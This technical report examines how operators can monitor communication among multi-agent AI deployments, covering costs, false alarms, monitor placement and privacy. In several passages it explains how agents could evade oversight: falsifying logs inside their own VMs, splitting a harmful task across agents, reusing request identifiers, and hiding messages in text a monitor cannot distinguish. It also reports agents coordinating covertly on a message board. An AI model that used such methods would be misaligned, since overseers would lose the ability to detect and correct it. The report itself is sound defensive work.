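Collection also takes processor time. AgentSight causes an average slowdown of 2.9%, equal to the work of about 29 machines in a busy fleet of 1,000. Introspection's overhead ranges from almost nothing to several times a task's normal running time, depending on how often it interrupts the VM.

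### Storing packets or messages

A 100-gigabit-per-second link at 30% use carries 3.75 gigabytes per second. A full copy of a day's traffic takes up 324 terabytes, or twice that if the link is equally busy in both directions. By comparison, one million 4-kilobyte agent messages, each about 650 words long, take up 4 gigabytes.

Flow records fall between the two. The table assumes that the average connection carries one megabyte and that its record takes 50 bytes.

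| Record | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Full packets | 324 terabytes | 118,000 terabytes |
| Flow records | 16 gigabytes | 5.9 terabytes |
| Agent messages | 4 gigabytes | 1.5 terabytes |

Few operators would keep full packets for a year. A 2021 rule required US federal agencies to keep event logs for 30 months but full packets for only 72 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). Some security experts worried about even the 72-hour requirement, citing storage costs and the limited value of encrypted packets. On this link, 72 hours of packets would take up 972 terabytes, while 30 months of agent messages would take up under four. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the packets would cost about $19,400 a month and storing the messages about $73.

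The US Office of Management and Budget replaced the rule in May 2026 with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, which requires agencies to have enough "hot and cold storage" to investigate attacks. Logs must now stay searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a blog post by Elastic, which sells log software. Storing the million daily messages costs too little to justify keeping them for less time.

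The 4 gigabytes contain only the messages agents sent each other, so they omit shared files, software downloads and any connection a script makes, such as C's upload of its test results. An investigator using them could read A's claim that the parser was ready but couldn't check whether C ever fetched it. The 324-terabyte packet copy includes the omitted traffic, though usually encrypted.

### A thousand false alarms a day

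Suppose that 10 of the million daily messages are harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are true is:

bd / (bd + (1 - b)f)

Here b is the share of messages that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With b = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.001, 0.9% of alerts are for harmful messages, so a reviewer would check about 112 alerts for each harmful message found. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's roughly 1,000 alerts would take 84 hours, a full working day for ten or eleven people.

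Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, says that security researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In this example, the monitor could wrongly flag at most nine harmless messages in a million if half its alerts were to be true.

Research on monitors often allows much higher false-alarm rates. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports detection at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. It scores whole conversations, which leaves fewer items to flag, but if the million messages made up 10,000 conversations, a 10% rate would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. An operator can't assume that a monitor that scores well at a 10% false-alarm rate will detect much at the rate its reviewers can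 handle.

Giving the monitor more detail can make it less useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of other models' work. Giving the reviewers a detailed trace of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In a test set with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the trace was worth having if a miss was more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of a million daily messages were harmful, the same rates would add about 210,000 false alarms a day and prevent one miss a week, so a miss would have to be 1.5 million times as bad as a false alarm. A simple remedy, labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points in the study.

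### Filtering in stages

An operator can put several filters in a row, so that each examines only what the one before it flagged. The rates in this example are invented, but the first two filters together match the monitor above.

| After this stage | Harmless messages left | Harmful messages left |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 999,990 | 10 |
| Fixed rules pass on 5% of harmless and 95% of harmful messages | 50,000 | 9.5 |
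| A small model passes on 2% and 95% of those | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| A larger model reads the surrounding conversation and passes on 5% and 90% | 50 | 8.1 |

The last filter cuts the reviewers' work from 84 hours to about five, but the system misses nearly one more harmful message a day. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, because a third filter is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message if two filters have already done so.

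Measured results show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. gu-log (2026), a secondary account of that post, reports that the first of the model's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But it also reports that, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. At these rates, the second stage would cut false alarms on a million calls from 85,000 to 4,000, which is still far too many for people to read one by one.

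*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. Reviewing all 100,000 at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time staff. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitors escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

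With so little human review, random checks won't show an operator what its filters miss. In the example, the three filters miss about two messages in a million, so a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged messages would have a 0.2% chance of finding one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known bad outputs to the reviewers' queue to test whether people catch them. An operator can test the filters the same way, and 100 planted messages of one type would give a usable estimate of the miss rate for that type.

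Reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this effect in its model of an agent guard, so the best threshold for an alert depends on how many alerts the guard has already sent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers recognise 95% of harmful messages when they get 58 alerts a day but only 60% when they get 1,009. They would then find 7.7 harmful messages a day with the third filter and 5.4 without it, even though the filter discards some harmful messages.

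Some evidence suggests that people miss a lot when asked to approve a steady stream of actions. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their work, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). The testers were approving commands as they worked, so trained staff with a short list of alerts would probably do better.

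Reviewing agents instead of single events also saves work. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) looked for fraud in agents' payments, half of which were under one cent. At an assumed $1 per review, the detector would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments, including $123 for human review. Even at ten cents per review, it would cost more than the payments were worth. The paper concludes that a person should examine an agent once there is enough evidence against it. For messages, the operator could group alerts by conversation, so that a reviewer reads 20 alerts about A and C together.

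### The cost of model-based review

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its current classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, add roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, down from 23.7% for the first version. Press articles often say that having one model check another's output adds over 20%, a figure that comes from that first version. Srikumar and Nguyen use it to argue that real-time monitoring is expensive, then note later in the same article that the cost has fallen to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the first version's cost by multiplying the amount of text each classifier would process by Anthropic's list prices.

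Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the designs that led to the reduction.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the previous system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
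| A probe, then a classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the compute because it had to read everything. The fourth replaces it with an activation probe, which needs little computation because it reuses numbers the monitored model already produced while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. In about 198,000 attempts to break the fourth design, testers found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the other designs.

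Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They warn that checking everything with an equally capable model could double the cost. They used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and called on a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

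Operators of agents can't all budget 1% for a probe. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so the provider or an operator who hosts the model can run one, but a customer who rents the model through an API can't. Both companies also trained their systems to recognise particular dangerous requests, not coordination among agents. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and agents' conversations are often very long.

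OpenAI offers the closest example of monitoring agents at this scale. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has extended its monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

An operator without a probe could use a small model instead. *StepShield* (2026) puts the cost of a check by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, at $0.0003 per agent step. At that price, checking a million messages a day would cost $300 a day. Fixed rules settled 74.2% of the steps in the paper's test without calling the model, and the same rate here would reduce the daily cost to about $77. Human review would cost far more, since 84 hours at an assumed $30 an hour comes to $2,520.

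The price rises steeply if the model rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested work this way. For a conversation of n equally long messages, the number of messages the monitor reads in total is:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

A conversation of 100 messages therefore requires 5,050 readings instead of 100. The $300 would become about $15,000 a day if the price depended only on the amount of text, though providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. A harness log that saves every request to the model in full would also grow, from 4 gigabytes a day to about 200. An operator can avoid both increases by storing only the new text at each step and giving the monitor a short summary of the rest, but the summary could leave out the earlier message that makes the latest one suspicious.

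Blocking also makes agents wait. At 5.6 seconds per message, the time Gosmar and Dahl measured for a small model on a laptop, a million checks would add up to 65 days of waiting across all agents. If only 5% of messages needed the model, the total would be a little over three days. Claude Code's auto mode uses this approach, with a fast filter for most tool calls and a deeper check for uncertain ones (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the checks may have a small effect on delay and cost. Even when the average wait is short, the few messages that go to a person can take much longer.

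### Privacy at shared points

Each false alarm that reaches a reviewer exposes a harmless message to a stranger. At 1,000 false alarms a day, reviewers would read 365,000 harmless messages a year, some containing customer records or passwords. The third filter in the example reduces this to about 18,000 a year. However, the filters process far more messages than the reviewers read, and if another company hosts the model used as a filter, the operator also sends that company the text.

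A monitor in the harness reads one agent's text, which usually belongs to the organisation that runs the agent. A monitor at a shared service may read text from several organisations. Suppose a hospital and an insurer rent space in the same file store, and its provider monitors the content. An alert could show a patient's record to the provider's staff, who have no part in the patient's care. If the provider sent all alerts to both customers, the insurer could read the record too.

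The provider could give each customer only its own log, but then neither customer could match a write by the hospital's agent with a read by the insurer's. As a compromise, the provider could do the matching without reading any content. It would open the file only if the match looked suspicious and the contract with both customers allowed it. The match alone would still reveal some information, such as the fact that the hospital and the insurer are dealing with each other.

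Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the shared format for agents' logs should include privacy protections from the start, covering what goes into the log, who can read it and how long it is kept. One such protection is redaction, which removes sensitive details before anyone reads the text. The table shows what an overseer would have after A sends D a short message.

| Record | What the overseer reads | What the overseer loses |
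|---|---|---|
| Full text | "D, use key 7Q-4418 to open Jane Roe's file." | Nothing |
| Redacted text | "D, use key [secret] to open [name]'s file." | Which key to cancel and whose file is at risk |
| Coded text | "D, use key K83 to open N12's file." | The same details, unless someone authorised looks up the codes |
| Metadata only | A sent D 43 bytes at 14:02 | What A asked D to do |

Coded text keeps more evidence than redaction because the same key always gets the same code. If K83 appears again in a message from D to B, the overseer can tell that the key has spread without seeing the key itself. The table that links codes to real values becomes the most sensitive record, so the people who review alerts shouldn't control it.

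Both methods depend on software that recognises sensitive details. If 100,000 of the daily messages contain one sensitive detail each and the software finds 99% of them, 1,000 stay readable every day. The software can also remove the part that made a message harmful. The operator can reduce that risk by running the automated filters on the full text and redacting only what people read, but the filters then need access to every unredacted message.

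Metadata-only collection avoids storing the text, so there is much less to steal or misuse, but the overseer can't distinguish A's request for a test from a request for a password. Metadata can be sensitive too. McDonald and Bar Or could often identify a conversation's topic from the sizes and times of encrypted packets.

Deleting content sooner also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is important. OpenAI's agents left their first note in the package repository 69 days before the company linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. If an operator in that position had deleted message content after 30 days, investigators would have lost the first five weeks of the agents' notes.

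## Which combination of monitoring points suits which deployment?

No monitor in the three-host example records all four paths, and each monitor costs money. The operator therefore has a covering problem, which is to find the cheapest set of monitoring points that records every path at least k times. If k = 1, one failed monitor can leave a path unrecorded. Setting k = 2 preserves another record when one monitor fails, and it lets the operator compare records to find false or missing entries.

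### The cheapest cover for three hosts

Suppose the monitors cost 2 for the physical switch, 3 for Host 1's hypervisor, 2 for Host 2's kernel and 1 for the file store's log. The units are invented and include staff time. Let s, h, n and l stand for these four monitors, each equal to 1 if the operator installs it and 0 if not. The operator wants to minimise:

2s + 3h + 2n + l

Each path sets one condition:

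- A to B: h ≥ k
- C to D: n ≥ k
- A to C: s + h + n ≥ k
- A to D, through a file: s + l ≥ k

These conditions follow from what each monitoring point can observe, and metadata counts as a record. On the indirect path, a point qualifies only if it records both A's write and D's read. The last condition therefore leaves out the hypervisor, which handles only the write, and Host 2's kernel, which handles only the read.

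For k = 1, the first two conditions require the hypervisor and kernel monitors, which together cost 5 and also cover A to C. Covering the file path then requires either the store log, at a cost of 1, or the physical switch, at a cost of 2. The lowest-cost combination is therefore the hypervisor, kernel and store log, which costs 6 and covers every path the physical switch does.

The four original monitors cannot meet k = 2, which requires two records of every path, because only the hypervisor records messages from A to B and only the kernel records those from C to D. The operator therefore has to add monitors at the agents' own endpoints. If a harness log costs 1 per agent, four harness logs, the switch and the store log record every path twice for a total cost of 7. But both records of A's messages to B would then come from inside the agents' own VMs, where two agents that wanted to hide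 an exchange might be able to falsify them. If the operator also requires at least one record of every path from outside the agents' VMs and containers, the cost rises to 10, which covers all four original monitors and one harness log on each host.

Counting metadata as equal to content can also make a weak solution look good. If the operator turns on reflective relay, A's packets to B pass through the physical switch, and the first condition becomes s + h ≥ k. The switch and the kernel then cover everything for 4. But the switch would record only the times and sizes of A's encrypted messages to B, and couldn't show that D read the file A wrote. An operator who needs content should count only the points that record it, and then only the two harnesses would cover A to B.

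Four monitors allow only 16 combinations, but 40 allow about a trillion. For a large fleet, an operator can use optimisation software or repeatedly add the monitor with the lowest cost per newly covered path. This simpler method doesn't always find the cheapest combination. In the example, the switch, the kernel and the store log tie for the lowest cost per path at the first step, and starting with the switch leads to a total cost of 7.

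Knowing which paths to list is harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on interviews with companies in mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. Agents working for different people may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. An operator who lists only the connections somebody designed would miss these paths.

### Joining the records

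The k = 1 cover produces three logs, and an overseer often needs more than one of them to understand an exchange. The operator could do without the store log if it could match the hypervisor's record of A's write with the kernel's record of D's read, but the match would be a guess because the hypervisor records only the size and time of an encrypted write. Three kinds of information make matching more reliable.

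| Record | Identity | Clock | Request identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's harness log | Agent instance | A's VM | Yes, if the harness creates one |
| Host 1's hypervisor | Port on the virtual switch | Host 1 | No, because it is inside the encryption |
| Host 2's kernel | Process and container | Host 2 | Only if a hook copies the text before encryption |
| File store's log | Credential | Host 3 | Yes, if the client sends one |

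Each log uses a different kind of name for the agent. To match these names, the operator needs a register of which agent instance had which port, container and credential, and when. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a lasting identifier for every instance, because an identifier for the agent's model or type can't distinguish between copies of the same agent.

Differences between machines' clocks make it harder to match their records. If each clock can be wrong by up to e seconds, two records of the same event can differ by up to 2e seconds in either direction, so the operator has to search a window of 4e seconds for the matching record. If the error is half a second and the store handles 50 requests per second, that window contains about 100 requests. If the error is one millisecond, it usually contains only the matching one. The store's own log avoids this problem for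 a write and a later read, since one clock times both.

A request identifier is a random string that the harness or a gateway attaches to a tool call. Every service that receives the call copies the string into its log, so a search for it finds all the records of that call. Scripts often don't pass the identifier on, and an agent that controls its harness could reuse an old one. Having a gateway create the identifier is safer, and investigators can fall back on identity and time to match the records of requests that don't have one.

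Pramod and colleagues also note that a combined record of several agents lists each message between them twice, once as sent and once as received. The operator should check for messages that appear only once, then remove the extra copies before counting. If A's log shows a message to C and C's log doesn't, either the message never arrived or one of the logs is wrong.

### Separate teams

Records from different monitoring points are useful together only if the same people read them. Suppose that in one hour, the network team sees B connect to C for the first time, the endpoint team sees C run a new script, and the storage team sees an unusually large upload from C. Each kind of event happens in about 1% of ordinary hours, and each team investigates only events that happen in less than 0.1% of hours, so nobody investigates. Yet if the events were unrelated, all three would happen in the same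 hour only once in a million hours.

The events may well be related for an innocent reason, such as a new project, so the real chance is much higher than one in a million. But someone with all three records could ask about the project, while each team on its own has no reason to.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar gap in the screens on which people approve agents' actions. Each screen lists one agent's tools, and none shows the full sequence when one agent's work triggers another's. They also warn that reviewers who share the work may each assume that somebody else will catch a problem. They inferred these threats rather than observing them, but the threats fit OpenAI's experience in 2026, when word of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders responsible for detecting incidents.

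### A task split among agents

The strongest reason to join records is that agents can each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a harmful goal split into several requests that achieve it together, though none does alone. In one of their examples, the requests include finding a company's staff portal, drafting an email from its IT department and opening an email account. Each could be ordinary office work, but together they prepare for stealing passwords.

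In that example, one agent does everything. Pramod and colleagues point out that an orchestrator could instead give each request to a different agent, so that no single agent's record reveals the goal. A monitor that reads each record separately then has the same limitation as one that reads a single conversation one message at a time.

Their experiments suggest how much such a monitor might miss. They tested monitors on synthetic conversations with single agents, allowing false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, found 78% of the harmful conversations when it rated each of the agent's messages alone, and 94% when it also saw the whole conversation up to that message. Gemma 4 had also written the agents' side of the conversations. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with tasks spread over several agents.

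Even with the full conversation, the monitor's alarms were often badly timed. At best, its first alarm came between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in 43% of harmful cases. Most of its other alarms came too early, often during preparations that were harmless in themselves. An operator who blocked agents on such alarms would often stop them before they had done anything wrong.

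There is also evidence that dividing a task between models can get around the safeguards on each one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models working together produced code with security flaws in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Checking each model separately would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Pramod and colleagues call the orchestrator's record the natural place to watch, because it contains every request the orchestrator sends. This makes the orchestrator's harness log a good choice when the budget allows only one monitoring point. Agents that divide work on a shared message board have no orchestrator, and the closest equivalent to the harness log is the board's log.

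### Who may install what

An overseer can join only the records it is allowed to collect. The table shows who can normally install each monitor in three kinds of deployment.

| Monitoring point | One operator with its own hardware | Tenant renting cloud VMs | Agents of several organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | Operator | Provider | Each organisation, on its own network |
| Hypervisor | Operator | Provider | Each organisation or its cloud provider |
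| Kernel | Operator | Tenant, inside its VMs | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Harness | Operator | Tenant, unless another company hosts the agent | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Shared service or gateway | Operator | Tenant, or the provider if it runs the service | Whoever runs the service |
| Who can see the whole | Operator | Neither tenant nor provider alone | Nobody, unless the organisations share records |

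**One operator with its own hardware** can install the k = 1 cover, add harness logs for content, and give one team access to everything. The store log is worth including even if the agents have no reason to deceive anyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A log of who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

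An operator may also wrongly assume that it runs every agent involved. If a customer sends an agent to a help desk designed for people, the operator can't monitor that agent's endpoint.

**A tenant renting cloud VMs** can't monitor the hypervisor, so it needs another way to monitor A's messages to B. The provider's traffic mirroring can capture them if it copies packets between VMs on the same host and supports the chosen machine type. If C and D run in containers inside a VM that the tenant rents, the tenant controls their kernel and can monitor it as before. The tenant can also log requests to the file store, either by running the store itself or by turning on the provider's access log. It then has the same monitoring points as the operator, except that mirroring replaces the hypervisor monitor.

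If mirroring isn't available, the tenant can use the provider's firewall to block direct connections between A and B, and make both communicate through a gateway in a third VM. This works only as long as no agent obtains the tenant's cloud credentials.

The provider can observe traffic between different tenants' VMs, while each tenant can monitor only its own. But the provider usually can't read the content and may not know which VMs contain agents. The provider and the tenants therefore need each other's help to reconstruct an exchange between two tenants' agents, and a tenant that might need the provider's records after an incident should have access to them written into its contract beforehand.

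When agents belong to **several organisations**, each organisation records its own half of an exchange. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a common identity system that links every agent to a responsible organisation, and a shared log that no participant can alter unnoticed. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents. A signature proves only that the organisation stands by the record, not that the event happened, so the record has to be checked against the other side's. If a buyer's signed log shows an order for 100 servers and the supplier's shows 1,000, an investigator can start with that order.

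Agreement is a bigger obstacle to this than technology. Identity systems from different vendors may not work together, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Participants may also be reluctant to show competitors what their agents are doing.

Some patterns are visible only to whoever runs the shared service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit channel for communicating. If agents on an online marketplace behaved the same way, each seller's log would show only its own price changes, and only the marketplace operator could see all the prices rise together. Sellers would profit from the increase, so they would have little reason to report it. The operator would therefore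 have to make monitoring a condition of taking part, and might need an outside auditor if it earned a commission on the higher prices.

On the open internet, there may be no common rules. An organisation can then record only its own agents' side of each conversation, and it is safest to assume that any other agent may be hostile.

### Network first, kernel first or gateway first

Few operators can install everything at once, and vendors disagree about where to start. The argument for starting with the network is that a monitor there can cover machines on which nobody has installed anything, including ones the operator didn't know were running agents, and is harder for an agent to reach. Vercel and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in this argument, because Vercel sells sandboxes with a host-level firewall and NVIDIA sells the cards that run its DPU monitor. Network monitoring's main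 weaknesses are encryption and traffic that stays on one host.

Monitoring at the kernel is useful because it records what agents did through scripts. Its main drawback is that someone has to install a monitor on every machine. Sysdig promotes the extra detail and sells software to record it. Edera's founder warns against relying on a shared kernel, and the company sells separate kernels.

A gateway is useful because it can refuse a tool call before any harm is done, and because it is often the only monitoring point that organisations with separate infrastructure can agree to share. It depends on network rules that block every other route to the same service. Companies that sell gateways have a commercial interest in describing an agent's work as a series of tool calls.

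Each vendor is right about a real gap in the other approaches, but where to start depends on the deployment. An operator that doesn't know where its agents are should start by monitoring the network. One with known agents in containers on its own hosts would learn more from monitoring the kernel. A tenant whose agents mostly use a few services can start with a gateway if it can block the routes that bypass it. Buyers of any product should give the vendor their own list of communication paths and ask which ones the product doesn't record.

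### The limit of full observation

Even a complete set of monitors may not be enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that some coordination is undetectable under full observation, because agents can hide a message in text that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

The consequence for a monitor is simple. Let d be the share of messages with hidden content that it flags, and f the share of ordinary messages that it flags. If the two kinds of message have exactly the same distribution, then:

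d = f

A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary messages would catch 1% of those with hidden content, which is no better than choosing at random. Raising k doesn't help, because ten copies of the same sentence contain no more evidence than one.

Hidden messages limit what monitoring can guarantee, but it is less clear how often they matter in practice. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which language models passed hidden messages without equally capable overseers detecting them, and larger models did this better. But many of the messages on OpenAI's board were readable, and for most operators, unmonitored readable messages are the more urgent problem.

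Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend designing systems to limit the harm from undetected coordination, and monitoring for its consequences. A marketplace operator can take the second approach by watching for prices that rise together, which doesn't require finding any message between the sellers.

The first approach includes narrowing the channels. In a structured handoff, agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an insurance agent that passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount and a list of documents. Software can reject a form that breaks the rules, and the handoff is a convenient place to log.

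A form also limits how much hidden information can pass. If its fields allow n₁, n₂ and n₃ values, one form can carry at most this many bits:

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃

Suppose each form A sends to C contains one of four actions, one of 64 file names and one of four priorities. Each form can then carry at most 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 bits. At 100 forms a day, the limit is 1,000 bits a day, or 125 bytes, enough for about 20 words of plain English. This limit applies whether or not a monitor detects anything. A single four-kilobyte free-text message has room for 32,000 bits, although only some of that could carry hidden content without looking odd.

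The limit depends on the number of forms, so the operator has to restrict that too. Sending 70,000 of these forms, as many as the messages and files on OpenAI's July board, could convey about 15,000 words. Agents could also convey information by choosing when to send a form. A gateway that releases forms at fixed times would remove most of that signal but add some delay.

Structured handoffs can also improve ordinary work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. The paper describes a booking agent that receives a free-text request for a flight to Sydney, guesses the departure airport and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request had come on a form, the empty airport and cabin fields would have prompted the agent to ask. Forms don't prevent every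 misunderstanding, because two organisations may mean different things by a field such as "deadline".

Many tasks can't be handled through fixed fields alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential to agents' ability to handle varied work. But a single open field, such as the insurance agent's supporting documents, restores most of the capacity for hidden messages. A gateway could have another model reword free text before delivery. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, this can block many hidden signals but not all, and it would suit program code poorly, because every character may matter.

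The operator can still narrow the channels that the work doesn't need. In the three-host example, A and C have to share the parser, so their exchange will stay open and need a monitor. If D doesn't need A's files, the operator can withdraw D's permission to read them. This closes the path from A to D through the store, removes its condition from the covering problem, and lowers the cost of the cheapest cover from 6 to 5.
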